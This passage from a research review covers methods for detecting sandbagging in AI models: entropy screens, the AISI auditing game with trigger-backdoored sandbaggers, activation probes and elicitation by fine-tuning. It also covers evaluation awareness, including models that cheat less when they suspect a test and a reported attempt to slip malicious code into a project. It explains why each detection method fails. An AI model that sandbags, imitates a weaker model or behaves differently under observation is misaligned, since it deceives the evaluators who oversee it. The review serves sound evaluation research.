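| Instruction | Accuracy, 3 | Entropy, 3 | Accuracy, 3.1 | Entropy, 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4 | 0.971 | 40.8 | 0.983 |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9 | 0.922 | 32.6 | 0.921 |
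| Deliberately underperform | 21.7 | 0.696 | 22.3 | 0.597 |
| Imitate a weaker model | 14.2 | 0.530 | 18.5 | 0.502 |
| Give wrong answers | 13.5 | 0.859 | 18.2 | 0.836 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9 | 0.006 | 12.8 | 0.202 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9 | 0.803 | 18.4 | 0.621 |

The screen flagged a problem if entropy was below 0.90 and one letter made up more than 40% of answers. It missed the vague instruction, which lowered each model's accuracy by more than eight points. The instruction to give wrong answers lowered accuracy far more, but the screen missed it too because the wrong answers were spread over many letters.

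Llama-3-8B picked the letter I 99.9% of the time under the most elaborate instruction, which was to find the right answer and then avoid it. It gave the same letter when the prompt contained only the answer format and no question. Low entropy can therefore also mean that the model failed to follow a complicated prompt.

A second check tested whether a model still did better on easier questions, which would show that it was responding to their content. This check agreed with the entropy screen on only three of the six adversarial instructions for each model. Under "deliberately underperform", both models heavily favored one letter but still did better on the easier questions. An auditor who threw out those answers as meaningless would lose information about the models' ability.

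The first feature failed even though it had been used for decades. Someone then looked at the answers and found a different feature that was just as simple. A learned discriminator might have found it without anyone looking. In the second study, the total variation distance between Llama's letters with and without the instruction was 0.481. Cacioli did not train a classifier, but this distance means that one could have been right 74% of the time from the letters alone, and about 25 held-out answers would have given it an 80% chance of detecting the change.

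But training that classifier would have required honest answers, and an auditor facing a real sandbagger may have none. Entropy can be used without them because a well-made test spreads its correct answers over all the letters, and a model that answers honestly should spread its answers in roughly the same way. This advantage weakens on very hard tests, where an honest model that is mostly guessing may also favor one letter. Cacioli acknowledges that the false positive rate is unknown.

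### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers at AISI and partner organizations. One of them, the red team, prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the organizers confirm that these models still had the ability they were hiding. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion.

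A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the original models the red team had started from. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. The table shows its confidence that each model was sandbagging.

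| Model | What it did | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Did not sandbag; overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Did not sandbag; switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Did not sandbag; copy of the small honest model | 95 | 95 |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two of the five in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5 correct per phase. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to claim that a model was sandbagging.

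**Reading and prompting.** The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, which defeated the methods that use only text. Their mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a less able system, and the blue team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five safe to deploy. The team also tried more than a dozen system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any raised a model's score suspiciously. Several honest models improved at least as much as the sandbaggers.

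Expectations can strongly shape how people read transcripts. Yew was the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its behavior suspicious because they expected a more capable model. A two-sample test comparing Yew with the honest model would have found no difference, although the rules barred the team from working out where each model came from. The same test would also have been reassuring about Cedar, to the extent that its imitation succeeded, because matching answers can't distinguish a weak model from one pretending to be weak.

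The blue team had done better in a trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, suspected the other and accused no honest model. One of the sandbaggers had learned from the output of a model told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. The person-fit and entropy experiments also used models told to misbehave, so their results probably overstate how well those methods would work against a good imitation. Nobody tried either method on Cedar. An accurate imitation would copy the weaker model's pattern of passes and failures along with its choice of letters, so both methods would probably miss it.

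An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The blue team had no examples of honest and sandbagged answers from the same model to train probes on, so it instead trained them to tell from activations whether the same model was playing an honest or a dishonest character.

The probes were the most successful method of the first phase. They gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tests, but the team did not trust these scores enough to act on them. The double negatives in Baobab and Oak also produced high scores, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high only because the team compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger, more varied set. On Oak, the probes' scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the trigger restored its full ability.

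Further training, the last substitute, worked best. The blue team trained models using a single correct demonstration of a task each time. It expected that one example would unlock a hidden ability but teach an honest model little. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, the only model left, or try the method on the hacking challenges. When researchers trained Oak on a hacking challenge after the game, its score rose by 35 points.

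The size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding, since the trigger raised Oak's score on those challenges by only 13 points. Honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the trusted small model gained ten on a reasoning test. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. A further-trained model is therefore an unreliable reference sample, because its gains may come from abilities the original was hiding or from what it has just learned.

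Training on one task and testing on another did not solve this. Cedar's improvements carried over between most tasks, but some of the trusted model's did too. Oak's hardly carried over at all because it sandbagged on only one kind of task.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure ability, whether or not they can detect it. This is more useful to an auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be than to one who needs to know whether the model was deceiving its testers. The training also requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research tasks, and a model that performed well whenever it appeared to be in training could defeat it. The study can't provide detection rates because it had only ten models and one blue team across both games.

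### When the model suspects a test

The remaining substitute is the same model in a setting with no signs of a test, which depends on the model not recognizing the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, which means the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. An evaluation-invariant model can have any degree of evaluation awareness without misleading an auditor.

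AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, an auditor who compares an obvious test with a disguised one may be seeing test behavior in both.

Suppose the model always recognizes the obvious test, suspects the disguised one 96% of the time, and behaves completely differently when it suspects nothing. Only 4% of the disguised sample then shows its deployment behavior, so the total variation distance between the two samples is at most 0.04, and the best possible discriminator is right 52% of the time. It would need about 3,900 held-out answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A negative result from a few hundred answers would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves in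 deployment.

This is close to a worst case, because a model may consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Cheema cites a score from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, based on an investigator's examination of the model's internal states. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or in which direction.

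An auditor who can't remove the signs of a test can add one and measure how the model's behavior changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, the experiment measures the effect of a test cue on cheating, which can't be measured by counting how often a model says it suspects a test.

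The true effect of suspecting a test may be larger than the measured effect. If Fable 5.2 suspected a test half the time without the added line, and cheated 7% of the time when it did, it must have cheated 61% of the time when it suspected nothing to average 34%. If the line had changed nothing, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might already have suspected a test every time, or suspicion might not have affected its cheating.

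Evaluation awareness also makes model versions harder to compare. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during one of AISI's security tests. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. A monitor tracking the attack rate would show an improvement and a discriminator would detect a change, but neither could distinguish a better-behaved model from one that is better at recognizing tests.

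A provider can also use answers from its records of real use. Real requests differ from test questions, so a discriminator trained on answers from both would mostly learn to tell the requests apart. The provider could instead replay real requests inside the test set-up and compare a chosen score, such as whether the code runs, for the same request in both settings. This would help little with the chemistry questions, because few customers ask them and any such question may lead a model to respond as it would in a test.
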